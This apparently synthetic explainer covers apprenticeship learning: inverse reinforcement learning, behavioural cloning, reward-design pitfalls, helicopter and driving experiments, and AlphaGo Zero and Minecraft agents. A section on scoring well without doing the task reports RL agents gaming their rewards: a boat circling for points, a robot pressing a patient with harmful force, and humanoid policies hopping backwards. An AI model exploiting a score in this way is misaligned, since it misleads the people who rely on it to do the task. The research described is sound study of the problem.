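# Apprenticeship learning from an expert instead of a hand-written reward

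## What apprenticeship learning is

Apprenticeship learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from an expert who can already do it. The expert may be a person, an existing program or a stronger model. The usual alternative is for a programmer to write a reward function, a formula that scores every situation, and let the machine search for behaviour that scores well. Writing that formula can be hard. A competent driver, for example, keeps a safe distance, stays clear of pedestrians and the kerb, holds a reasonable speed and changes lanes sparingly, and constantly trades these aims off against each other without assigning numbers to them. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote that they could drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward for driving well. They pointed out that people teach young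 adults to drive by demonstration.

They defined apprenticeship learning as "the task of learning from an expert", and gave learning by watching, imitation learning and learning from demonstration as other names for it. Some authors use the name for a smaller set of methods. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019) lists it as a synonym for inferring the demonstrator's reward function, and puts behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict the expert's actions directly, under a separate heading. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, narrows the term further, to one algorithm for inferring rewards. However, *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) counts behavioural cloning as an apprenticeship method. Surveys of the whole area mostly use the term "imitation learning" instead.

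The narrow sense leaves out some of Abbeel and Ng's own work. Their 2005 paper, *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, took the reward as given instead of inferring it, and used a teacher's demonstrations to learn how a machine such as a helicopter responds to its controls. The wide sense is safer, and it also covers experts who correct and grade as well as demonstrate.

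### A car on a three-lane road

Apprenticeship learning describes tasks as Markov decision processes (MDPs), as does reinforcement learning (RL), in which a learner tries actions and keeps those that lead to more reward. One example is the driving simulator that Abbeel and Ng built for the 2004 paper. A car travels along a three-lane highway at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic, and the simulation advances ten times a second.

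A *state* describes the situation at one moment, here the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. An *action* is something the driver can do. The simulator's five actions are steering to the left, middle or right lane, and driving beside the road on the left or on the right. Because the car's speed is fixed, leaving the road is sometimes the only way to avoid a crash. The *transition probabilities*, or dynamics, give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state. They cover both the car's response to steering and the movements of the other traffic. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything about the past that still matters.

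A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. An example from driving is "keep right, but move to the middle lane when a car is less than three lengths ahead." One run of a policy from start to finish is a *rollout*. The sequence of states and actions in a rollout is a *trajectory*, and the number of steps is the *horizon*.

So far nothing makes one policy better than another. The *reward function* R does this by attaching a number to each state. A driver cares about more than the next tenth of a second, so what counts is the total reward over the whole drive, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. The *value* of a policy π is the average of that total over everything that might happen on the road:

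V(π) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]

Here s₀ is the starting state, s₁ the state one step later, and E stands for the average. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰ of its full size, or about 37%. RL looks for the policy with the highest value.

An example with invented numbers shows how sensitive such a formula can be. Each step in the right lane earns 1 point, each step in the middle lane earns half a point, and the discount factor is 0.99. A slow car is ahead on the right. Going round it means spending 30 steps in the middle lane, which gives up 0.5 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99²⁹), or about 13 points. Staying in the right lane leads to a collision at step 20, after which the simulation carries on. If the programmer has set the collision penalty at 10 points, discounting reduces it to 0.99²⁰ × 10, or about 8.2 points, so the best policy under this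 reward drives into the other car. The penalty has to exceed roughly 16 points to make going round the better choice. Few people would guess that threshold in advance, and it changes with the traffic, the lane scores and the discount factor.

Abbeel and Ng use MDP\R to mean a Markov decision process without its reward function. It still includes the states, actions, transition probabilities, discount factor and distribution of starting states. A program with an MDP\R can work out what is likely to happen if a car swerves left, but it has no basis for preferring that outcome to any other.

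Expert demonstrations take the place of the missing reward. In the 2004 experiments, one of the two researchers demonstrated each driving style by driving in the simulator for two minutes, which at ten samples a second gives a trajectory of 1,200 samples. Their method assumes that the driver was trying, perhaps without full success, to maximise some reward that nobody has written down. It also assumes that this reward is a weighted sum of known *features*, measurements such as "has just hit another car" or "is in the middle lane", so only the weights are unknown. *Learning from Observation*, a 2025 survey, still defines imitation learning as learning a policy in an MDP that has expert demonstrations instead of rewards.

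Expert demonstrations can also be used to learn the transition probabilities. The 2005 paper assumes the reward is known and estimates them from the teacher's flights. In later helicopter work, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) used the pilot's demonstrations to learn both the intended flight path, which determines the reward, and a model of how the helicopter moves.

### What experts give and what learners build

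A driving instructor demonstrates how to drive, corrects the pupil during the lesson, and may say afterwards which of two parking attempts was better. Apprenticeship learning can use all three kinds of instruction.

A *demonstration* is a recording of the expert doing the task. A *correction* is the expert's action in a situation that the learner brought about, such as when a car is already halfway onto the verge. Recordings of a good driver contain few moments like that, so corrections cover situations that demonstrations miss. A *judgement* is the expert's assessment of somebody else's behaviour, often a choice between two attempts. It requires the least skill, since many people who could not land a helicopter can tell a good landing from a bad one. But in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) remark that a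 preference between two trajectories generally gives less information per query than a demonstration, though they think it is a useful substitute where people find it hard to provide good demonstrations.

A learner can build a policy directly from this material, which is called behavioural cloning. It can also infer a reward function and stop there, which is enough for researchers who only want to know what motivates mice in a maze, an example from Bajgar and colleagues. Or it can infer a reward function and then train a policy to maximise it. Inferring a reward function from observed behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as RL with the input and output reversed, since it takes behaviour as input and produces a reward function.

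Gammelli and colleagues explain why it can help to infer a reward even when the goal is a policy, using the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular junction but have no basis for choosing a turn at junctions the expert never visited. An inferred reward might instead favor roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, a preference that applies anywhere in the city. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the learner having the right features and some way of planning a route once the reward is known.

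Learning the reward can also require different data from learning the policy. Bajgar and colleagues point out that once a learner knows braking is better than accelerating in some state, it may need no more information about rewards there to act well. Someone studying the driver's preferences might still want to know how much better braking is.

The main methods fall into this scheme as follows.

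| Method | Expert gives | Learner builds | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Demonstrations | Policy | Train a model to predict the expert's action in each recorded state |
| DAgger (dataset aggregation) | Demonstrations, then corrections | Policy | Run the learner, have the expert label the states it reached, retrain on all the data |
| Expert takeover | Demonstrations, then corrections | Policy | The expert takes control when the learner is unsure or going wrong, and the takeover becomes training data |
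| Matching feature expectations (the 2004 algorithm) | Demonstrations | Reward and policy | Alternate between guessing a reward and training on it until the learner's feature totals come close to the expert's |
| Maximum-margin IRL | Demonstrations | Reward and policy | Choose a reward that separates the expert's behaviour from worse alternatives as widely as possible |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | Demonstrations | Reward and policy | Choose the reward that fits the demonstrations and commits to as little else as possible |
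| Bayesian IRL | Demonstrations | Reward, usually then a policy | Start with probabilities over many possible rewards and update them on the expert's behaviour |
| Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) | Demonstrations | Policy, with a classifier as its reward | Reward the learner for actions that a trained classifier mistakes for the expert's |
| Learning from comparisons | Judgements | Reward model and policy | Train a model to predict which attempt the expert prefers, then use its output as the reward |
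| Imitation followed by RL | Demonstrations | Policy | Copy the expert first, then improve by trial and error on a separate reward or a program that checks results |

Some of these placements are debatable, especially GAIL's. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) groups it with the 2004 algorithm because both infer a reward from demonstrations and use it to extract a policy. *Learning from Observation* lists adversarial methods separately from IRL and describes them as reducing the difference between the learner's distribution of states and actions and the expert's. Both descriptions are accurate. The classifier serves as a reward during training, but it scores how closely behavior resembles the expert's, which is not the same as describing what the expert wants.

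### A short history

Software researchers began using the phrase "programming by demonstration" in the mid-1980s for systems in which a user performs a sequence of operations and the computer repeats it. A macro recorder is the simplest case. Factory robots had a physical equivalent, in which an operator moved the arm through a series of positions and the robot played them back. Playback works when every part on the line is identical and lies in the same place, and much of the later research concerns what to do when those conditions don't hold.

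One answer was to learn a mapping from situations to actions. ALVINN, a Carnegie Mellon University project that Dean Pomerleau described in 1988, trained a neural network to steer a vehicle from images of the road. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) gives the network's size as 30 by 32 input units, five hidden units and 30 output units, or fewer than 5,000 connections. *Learning to Fly* (Sammut and colleagues, 1992) applied the same general idea to piloting an aircraft in a simulator. According to Osa and colleagues, the term "learning from demonstration" caught on after Stefan Schaal and Christopher Atkeson used it in 1997. Their robot arm followed a demonstrated trajectory, with a reward that penalised departures from it. Abbeel and Ng later objected that this could not work on a highway, because traffic differs each time and the expert's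 exact path is useless.

The idea of inferring the goal behind behaviour is older and arose separately. Rudolf Kalman posed a closely related problem in control theory in 1964, and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning under that name in 1998. Ng and Russell (2000) presented three algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The first two need the expert's complete policy, while the third needs only a finite set of observed trajectories. They suggested apprenticeship learning as one use. They also identified a difficulty that researchers have worked on ever since, which is that many reward functions fit any given behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits all behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. Ng and Russell used rules of thumb to pick one reward. The method in the 2004 paper avoids the problem because it doesn't need to find the true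 reward, and guarantees only a policy that performs about as well as the expert.

As neural networks grew, copying people became a more common way to train them. AlphaGo, the program that beat a human master at Go in 2016, started from a network trained on human play. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents in Atari games and simulated robot tasks, including a backflip, by asking people which of two attempts they preferred. Developers now fine-tune language models on example answers, which is behavioural cloning applied to text, and many then train the models further on people's judgements of the models' own answers. In robotics, demonstrations remain a standard way to teach behaviour that is hard to specify. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives the example of how firmly to grip a wet cup.

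## Deciding whether a task is easier to show or judge than to score

A reward can be hard to write even when the goal is easy to say. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a driver perhaps really wants to maximise "personal happiness", but an RL program needs a number computed from things like lanes, gaps and speeds. Somebody has to translate happiness into those terms and decide, for instance, how many metres of following distance to give up for a faster arrival.

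Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, list what a complete driving reward might have to cover: progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience, and effects on everybody outside the car. Passengers, cyclists, manufacturers and regulators want different things, and the right balance between their interests may vary by region. The researchers examined ten published reward functions in detail and judged that each left out at least one item on the list, though they call this exercise highly subjective. Leaving an item out amounts to giving it a weight of zero, so a learner rewarded for progress but not comfort has no reason to avoid braking hard when that gets it there sooner.

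### How much a crash should cost

Even when the right items are present, their weights can be badly wrong. Knox and colleagues test for this by comparing three drives. In one the car arrives, in another it crashes halfway, and in the last it never leaves its parking space. If G is the total reward for a drive, there is some share of successful trips p at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

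G(parked) = p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that arriving earns 100 points, staying parked earns 0 and crashing loses 50. A car that crashes on two trips out of three then breaks even with a parked one, and any car that crashes slightly less often scores better on the road than parked. The penalty would have to be about 10 million points to move the break-even point to one crash per million kilometres, assuming ten-kilometre trips. A programmer who chose 50 because it looked substantial next to 100 would have set the penalty too low by a factor of 200,000.

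Published rewards contain errors of this kind. Knox and colleagues had enough information to test nine of the ten, which they did without discounting. Under seven of the nine, crashing halfway earns more than staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine allows about 2,000 times as many crashes as the researchers estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards hardly apply.

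One argument for the low penalties is that a beginner crashes constantly, so a realistic penalty may teach it not to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they would start from a policy that can already drive reasonably well, or raise the penalty to its true value as the driving improves.

### Adjusting the reward by hand

Engineers who don't know the weights usually resort to what Abbeel and Ng call manual tweaking. They write a reward, train a policy on it, watch the policy, then change the weights and retrain until the behaviour looks right. All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 RL practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function.

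Testing hand-written rewards can be slow. *What Makes a Model Breathe?* (2025), a study of simulated human bodies, reports that the training needed to test one reward function takes 12 to 72 hours on a modern workstation. Fifty such tests, run one after another, would take 25 to 150 days.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and picked the better landing in 148 pairs of video clips, 15 of which the participants saw. Five participants could check only which clip in each pair their weights scored higher. The other six also saw a single number, from −1 to 1, measuring how well their reward agreed with the expert's choices overall. The researchers trained policies only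 on the final rewards, because training one after each adjustment would have taken too long.

Participants without the agreement score adjusted the weights 50 times on average, and policies trained on their rewards landed on the pad in 20% of runs. With the score, the figures were 44 adjustments and 63%. The groups were tiny, and the 20% has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which one excellent reward and four useless ones would produce in a group of five. Still, a clearer view of an expert's judgements helped people write a reward here, which is some evidence for going to the expert in the first place.

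Tweaking can also produce a wrong reward. Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with RL training, over half of them doctoral students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns at random. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Even so, 53% of the participants submitted numbers that failed to encode the task for every placement of the food and water.

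For example, one participant gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, the best situation, and −1 to being both, the worst. Quenching thirst seemed more important than eating, so being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3. A learner adds up reward over time, so an agent standing at the water collects 0.3 on every step. The best policy under these sensible-sounding numbers is to stay there drinking and never eat. Most participants (83%) ranked situations by how good they seemed in this way, while only 30% mentioned rewards accumulating.

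A reward that works may also stop working when another part of the training set-up changes. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions for the grid by how well agents trained on them performed, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. This is one toy problem, and the correlation may differ elsewhere, but the result suggests that engineers may have to tune the weights again after such a change.

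Language models now do much of the work of writing and tweaking rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes candidate rewards as code, a learner trains on them, and the model revises the best one. These rewards typically perform far better than the ones people write, but they still vary a great deal. In one run, eight candidates for teaching a robot arm to press a button produced success rates from 0% to 89%. To pick the best, the system needs either another written score or a model that rates the behaviour from images. Tweaking rewards therefore takes much less labour than it did, but somebody still has to define success.

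### Scoring well without doing the task

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of a learner exploiting its score. An agent was trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would still reflect finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

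DeepMind (2020) explains the targets as a *shaping reward*, points given along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn. Shaping can change which behaviour is best unless it takes a special, "potential-based" form. Roughly, the learner then loses the points when it undoes its progress, so going in a circle earns nothing extra. Designers often don't use this form. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 driving papers they surveyed, including a penalty for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. None of the eight shaped rewards they studied in detail came with a guarantee that the best behaviour would stay the same.

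OpenAI proposed demonstrations as one remedy, reasoning that nearly everyone would try to finish the course and an imitator would do the same. It also thought a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough. Both seem plausible, but OpenAI didn't test either in the post.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a more recent case, in which a simulated robot scratches a patient's itch. A policy trained on a machine-written reward did well on the benchmark's main score, even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy did poorly on the benchmark's second score, which is meant to reflect what patients prefer. The simulator therefore had the information needed to catch the problem, but the main score made too little use of it.

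The walking and crawling tasks for a humanoid robot had a similar fault. Of 67 learned policies, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether this was only because RL finds strange solutions, the researchers scripted two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. These earned about as much, so the fault was in the score.

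### What wirelength misses in chip design

A score can also be inadequate when nobody is exploiting it. Early in chip layout, a designer places the large blocks, called macros, many of which are memory. RL programs for this task mostly minimise wirelength, an estimate of the wiring needed to connect the parts. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, point out that experts also consider how data flows through the chip and try to avoid notches and dead space. Nobody has a good formula for how these factors together affect the finished chip's performance, but finished expert layouts are easy to obtain.

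The researchers took 50 expert-assisted layouts for one design in each of two benchmark collections. They broke each layout into steps, as if the expert had placed the macros one at a time. Using these steps, they trained one kind of reward with inverse reinforcement learning and another to rate the expert's position for a macro above a random legal one. They then counted how often each reward ranked the expert's position first among random legal alternatives at each step.

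| Chip design | Random model | Wirelength | Inferred from demonstrations | Learned from comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ariane133 (in training) | 2% | 54% | 77% | 99% |
| superblue1 (in training) | 4% | 12% | 78% | 100% |
| ariane136 (new, similar) | 7% | 45% | 64% | 99% |
| superblue18 (new, unlike) | 9% | 14% | 38% | 9% |

The finished layouts are stronger evidence than agreement with the expert, because a policy can agree with the expert without making a better chip. On ariane133, the policy trained on wirelength used less wire than the expert, 7.2 metres against 7.7, but the total delay of late signals was 36% greater. On superblue1, it did worse than the expert even on wire, using 139 metres against 108, because the reward counted only an estimate for the macros. A policy trained on the inferred reward used 122 metres there and cut horizontal congestion from 4.61% to 0.17%, slightly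 below the expert's.

The learned rewards did poorly on superblue18, an unfamiliar chip. The reward learned from comparisons picked the expert's position there no more often than chance. A policy trained on that reward still beat the wirelength policy on every measure for the chip, so agreement with the expert is at best a rough guide to how well a reward will train a policy. A conventional placement program with no learned reward used less wire on superblue18 than either policy.

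### Four questions to ask about a task

Rewards are not always this hard to write, and experts are not always available. Four questions help in choosing how to teach a task:

1. Can a program check success? The check has to cover everything that matters, or come close enough that the gaps do no harm.
2. Can an expert do the task, with controls like the learner's and in a form somebody can record?
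3. Can an expert recognise the task done well, from the information they will actually see?
4. Can the learner practise safely, either in reality or in a simulator that resembles it?

If a program can check success and practice is safe, a written reward is the natural starting point. If no adequate check exists but an expert can do the task, demonstrations are the next option. Judgements are useful when an expert can recognise good performance but can't do the task, and for improving on demonstrations that are only adequate.

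Whether the learner can practice by trial and error limits the other choices. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) uses the example of a helicopter, which a learner starting at random would almost certainly crash on its first flight. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* adds that experimenting on students or patients also raises ethical objections. A system used in classrooms or clinics may therefore have to learn entirely from records of past decisions.

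That dissertation includes a test of such a learner with 104 undergraduates using a probability tutor. For each problem, students in two of the three groups chose whether to solve it alone, study a worked example or work through it with the tutor, and a policy overrode choices that differed from its own. One policy had learned from demonstrations, which were the decisions of 244 earlier students. The other had learned to maximise a reward from the records of 2,716 students. After adjustment for a pretest, students with the policy trained on demonstrations scored significantly higher on the final test, and their policy overrode them less than half as often. Neither policy had practised on live students, so the test compares two ways of learning from records and provides little evidence about RL that can practise freely.

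The table applies the questions to six tasks.

| Task | Can a program check success? | Can an expert do it? | Can an expert recognise it? | Is practice safe? | Source of teaching that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board game | Yes, the rules settle who won | Yes | Yes | Yes, in software | Written reward for the result |
| Folding laundry | Only crudely | Yes | Yes | Yes, but slow with real cloth | Demonstrations, then corrections |
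| Backflip by a simulated robot | Not easily | No, people cannot steer all the joints | Yes | Yes, in simulation | Judgements |
| Highway driving | Crashes yes, good driving no | Yes | Yes | Only in a simulator | Demonstrations, often with a reward inferred from them |
| Poem | No | Some can | Yes, though readers disagree | Yes | Examples, then judgements |
| Software fix | Largely, by running tests | Yes | Yes, by reading the change | Yes, in an isolated copy | Tests as the reward, plus expert review |

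Some of these answers could change. With a good enough camera system and an agreed definition of a neat pile, a program might score laundry well. How well a program can score a software fix depends on the quality of the tests. A change can pass all of them and still be unreadable or break something they don't cover, so a programmer should review it too. For the board game, expert games may still help a learner get started, but they aren't needed to determine whether it has won.

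### Whether showing is really easier

The two-minute driving demonstrations in Abbeel and Ng's simulator make the method look more practical than it often is. Many people can drive, and the simulator recorded everything they did. The chip designers' layouts were also easy to obtain, because experts had to produce them for their work anyway. Where neither condition holds, every demonstration takes up an expert's time. Recordings from ordinary life are easier to collect but uneven in quality. Students explore, make mistakes and change their approach, and *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* found that adding imperfect records without ranking them by quality made the learned policy worse.

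Experts cannot demonstrate some tasks, however much time they have, and have to judge attempts instead. The Gradient points out that people can easily see whether a simulated figure is running properly, but would find it almost impossible to specify the controls that make it run. A backflip is similar.

However, judges can only assess what they can see. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched videos and rated whether policies had completed their tasks. Their ratings correlated fairly well with the benchmark scores for a robot arm handling objects (0.78), but only weakly for robots assisting patients (0.36) and for humanoids (0.26). The researchers attribute this to video, which doesn't show how hard a robot presses and makes the forward speed of an odd gait hard to estimate. They recommend giving such measurements to any model that acts as a judge,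 and I expect they would help human judges too. The humanoid result is only weak evidence that the raters judged badly, though, because the benchmark there also rewards hopping backwards.

For some tasks, experts can neither show what to do nor judge whether it was done well. If nobody can yet treat a disease, no doctor can demonstrate the right treatment or tell at the time whether a new plan will work years later. The system can then learn only from the outcome, which somebody has to measure and score.

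### When to write the reward

A written reward is the better choice when the outcome is simple to check, the check measures what people care about, and the learner can practise easily. It is also useful when experts are mediocre, because rewarding results does not limit the learner to their level.

In such cases the reward should usually stay as simple as the task allows. In the grid with food and water, every available algorithm could learn from a reward of 1 for each step without hunger, but 97% of participants added hints anyway, and many of them ended up with a reward for the wrong task. With a simple reward, though, a learner may practise for a very long time before it succeeds even once, which is the best reason to add hints or have an expert get it started.

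Many tasks need both a program to score what it can measure and an expert to supply the rest. The parked-car test is useful whatever the source of the reward, and it requires no training run. It involves adding up the reward for each outcome in a few pairs where nobody would dispute which is better, then checking that the better one gets the higher total.

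## What an expert saves compared with reinforcement learning from scratch

Even a well-written reward gives no hint of how to earn it. In RL from scratch the learner has to find out alone, in a simulator (or occasionally on a real machine) that supplies only the rules and the reward. A typical procedure goes like this:

1. Start with a policy whose internal numbers are random, so that its actions are close to random as well.
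2. Run the policy for a batch of rollouts and record every state, action and reward.
3. For each action taken, estimate whether the reward that followed was higher or lower than usual from that state.
4. Adjust the policy so that the better actions become more likely and the worse ones less likely.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new policy, keeping some randomness so that it goes on trying alternatives.

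Step 3 can't improve the policy until some rollout earns more reward than the others. If they all fail equally, no action looks better than any other, so the policy stays random.

Some learners also build their own model of the environment. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, which trains three neural networks at once. One predicts the result of an action, one estimates future reward, and one chooses actions. The last two learn from imagined rollouts about 16 steps long, which the first network generates from remembered situations. This lets the learner get more out of each real attempt, but it still has to come across a reward before it can predict one.

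An apprentice differs from such a learner on five points.

| | RL from scratch | Apprentice |
|---|---|---|
| Where the goal comes from | A reward that somebody writes | The expert's behaviour, corrections or judgements, sometimes with a written reward as well |
| How good behaviour is first found | By chance or deliberate exploration | The expert shows it, unless the expert only judges |
| How much practice is needed | Often millions of attempts | None for plain copying, but the expert has to spend time |
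| Whether it learns human conventions | Only those that the reward or the environment enforces | Yes, including unspoken ones and bad habits |
| What limits its final skill | The reward, the simulator and the search | The expert's skill and the situations covered, unless the learner goes on to practise for results |

Conventions are easy to leave out of a reward because people follow them without thinking. Suppose the same learner controls every car in a simulated town and the reward covers only speed and collisions. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, so the cars may settle on either. A learner that copies local drivers will drive on the correct side without being told, but it will also copy their bad habits, such as rolling through stop signs.

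### Twenty steps with one way through

A demonstration can save a learner many failed attempts. For example, a task might have 20 steps with two possible actions at each step. One action is right, the other ends the attempt, and the only reward comes after the twentieth right action. A learner that acts at random succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or once in 1,048,576 attempts on average. The procedure above learns nothing from the attempts before the first success, because they all earn zero reward. One demonstration contains all 20 right actions, so a learner that repeats them succeeds on its first attempt.

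How long a million attempts take depends on where they happen. A simulator that runs ten attempts a second would need about 29 hours, and 1,000 copies running in parallel would need less than two minutes. A real robot that takes ten seconds to reset after each failure would spend 121 days on the resets alone. Faster computers help only up to a point. With 40 steps instead of 20, the same 1,000 simulators would need about three and a half years.

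Several assumptions make this close to a worst case. If a wrong action merely left the learner where it was, random play would finish in 40 actions on average. If 1,000 of the possible sequences worked instead of one, about one in 1,049 random attempts would succeed. If each right action earned a point, even a simple learner could learn the first step, then the second, and so on.

The learner in the example also keeps no record of its mistakes. When an attempt ends at step seven, it could record that the seventh action was wrong and never repeat it. A learner that does this fails at most 20 times, and ten times on average, even though the reward still comes only at the end. This method stops working only if the task hides which action was wrong, as a lock does when it gives no sign until somebody enters the whole combination. The learner could then do no better than avoid repeating a sequence,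 which takes about half a million attempts on average.

The example also overstates how much a demonstration helps, because nothing in it varies. Le Fil Robotique's *De 12 à 200 démonstrations* (2026) reports tests in which a cheap robot arm had to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere among distracting items. ACT, a widely used imitation method, succeeded in 1 of 40 tests after training on 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 after training on 100. One demonstration shows that a task is possible and roughly how to do it, but a robot needs many more to cope with objects in new places.

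### When a demonstration replaces deliberate exploration

Even a learner that never repeats a mistake has to make each one once to learn to avoid it. If each wrong action crashes a helicopter, the learner in the example would crash ten helicopters on average before it succeeded.

Abbeel and Ng took up this problem in their 2005 paper. The leading method at the time, E³, guaranteed near-optimal behaviour within a reasonable number of attempts. It did this by steering the machine towards the situations it had the least data on, so it would fly a helicopter into the parts of the flight range that cause crashes. The researchers' own first crash happened when a human pilot explored too aggressively, moving the control sticks through their extremes until the rotor head broke up in mid-air.

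With the reward given, their alternative has four steps:

1. Record a teacher doing the task several times, and measure the average reward the teacher earns.
2. Fit a model of the dynamics to all the data so far.
3. Find a policy that is as good as possible according to the model.
4. Run that policy on the real machine. If it earns nearly as much as the teacher did, stop. Otherwise add the new data and return to step 2.

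The learner never tries an action just to see what happens, because each policy is its best current attempt at the task. Abbeel and Ng proved that, with enough teacher data and enough test runs per round, the loop very probably ends with a policy close to the teacher's level or better. The number of rounds grows at most polynomially, rather than exponentially, with the size of the problem.

In the proof, the teacher's data make the model accurate in the situations the teacher usually reaches, so the model predicts the teacher's reward correctly. The learner uses the policy that does best in the model, so its predicted reward is at least as high as the teacher's. If that policy does clearly worse in reality, the model's prediction for it was too high, which can happen only if the policy often reaches situations where the model is inaccurate. The failed run collects data from those situations,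 which improves the model there. Since there are only so many such situations, these failures can happen only a limited number of times.

How accurate the model has to be follows from a result called the simulation lemma. Let H be the horizon and R the largest reward for one step. Suppose the model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most ε in familiar situations, and the policy leaves familiar situations in at most a share η of its runs. The model's estimate of the policy's total reward is then wrong by no more than

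H²εR + ηHR

If a task has 100 steps worth at most 1 point each, with ε = 0.00001 and η = 0.001, the error is at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 points out of about 100. For a task ten times as long, the first term grows a hundredfold, to 10 points out of 1,000, so long tasks need a considerably better model.

The theorem covers machines with a finite number of states and machines whose next state is a linear function of the controls and some known features of the present state, plus noise. Bad demonstrations are enough if they pass through the situations that a good policy would visit, because the learner uses them only to find out how the machine behaves. The theorem guarantees only that the learner will perform nearly as well as the teacher, and the loop stops once it does.

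Apprenticeship learning doesn't guarantee against crashes, since the learner improves by failing on the real machine. Abbeel and Ng claim only that a policy designed to fly well is usually gentler than one designed to explore. None of the dozens of policies they had flown jerked the helicopter about as the pilot had.

### Go without human games

The best-known experiment suggests the opposite. The 2016 version of AlphaGo learned first from human play and then from games against itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which started from the rules and random moves. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations, guided by its neural network. The search usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone, so the network trained to predict the search's choices and the eventual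 winner. As the network improved, so did the searches it guided.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the 2016 version of AlphaGo 100–0. The score exaggerates the harm done by learning from human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Two other comparisons are fairer. A network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, trained only to imitate human players, remained better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. After 40 days of training, a larger AlphaGo Zero also beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master used essentially the same learning method but had started from human games and kept some hand-made features.

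So human games saved little in Go, and they may have held the program back. However, Go is unusually well suited to learning without an expert. The rules are exact, a computer can play games quickly, and nobody disputes who has won. A random player facing itself also wins about half its games, so the reward distinguishes good play from bad from the start, and nothing like the 20-step problem arises.

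Even so, AlphaGo Zero needed far more practice than any person could get. At five games a day, its 4.9 million games would take about 2,700 years. It also learned "ladders", long forced sequences that capture stones across the board, only late in training, whereas human beginners learn them early.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

The video game Minecraft is a harder test of exploration. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make a table and a wooden pickaxe, dig stone for a stone pickaxe, find and smelt iron for an iron pickaxe, and then dig deep underground. Random button-pressing almost never gets far through these steps, and there is no equally weak opponent to beat along the way.

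For Video PreTraining (VPT) in 2022, OpenAI had contractors record about 2,000 hours of Minecraft play together with their key presses and mouse movements. It trained a model on these recordings to infer the actions from video, used that model to label some 70,000 hours of video from the internet, and trained an agent to imitate the labeled play. It then improved the agent by RL, with rewards for obtaining items on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The agent made the pickaxe, which requires several diamonds, in 2.5% of ten-minute games. An agent that began the same RL from random weights earned almost no reward.

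A few months later, Hafner and colleagues showed that an agent can learn to find diamonds in Minecraft without human recordings, although the earlier result had looked like strong evidence that it couldn't. Their agent, DreamerV3, found diamonds reliably across repeated training runs of 100 million steps. At the game's 20 steps a second, each run is about 58 days of play, compared with roughly eight years of video for VPT.

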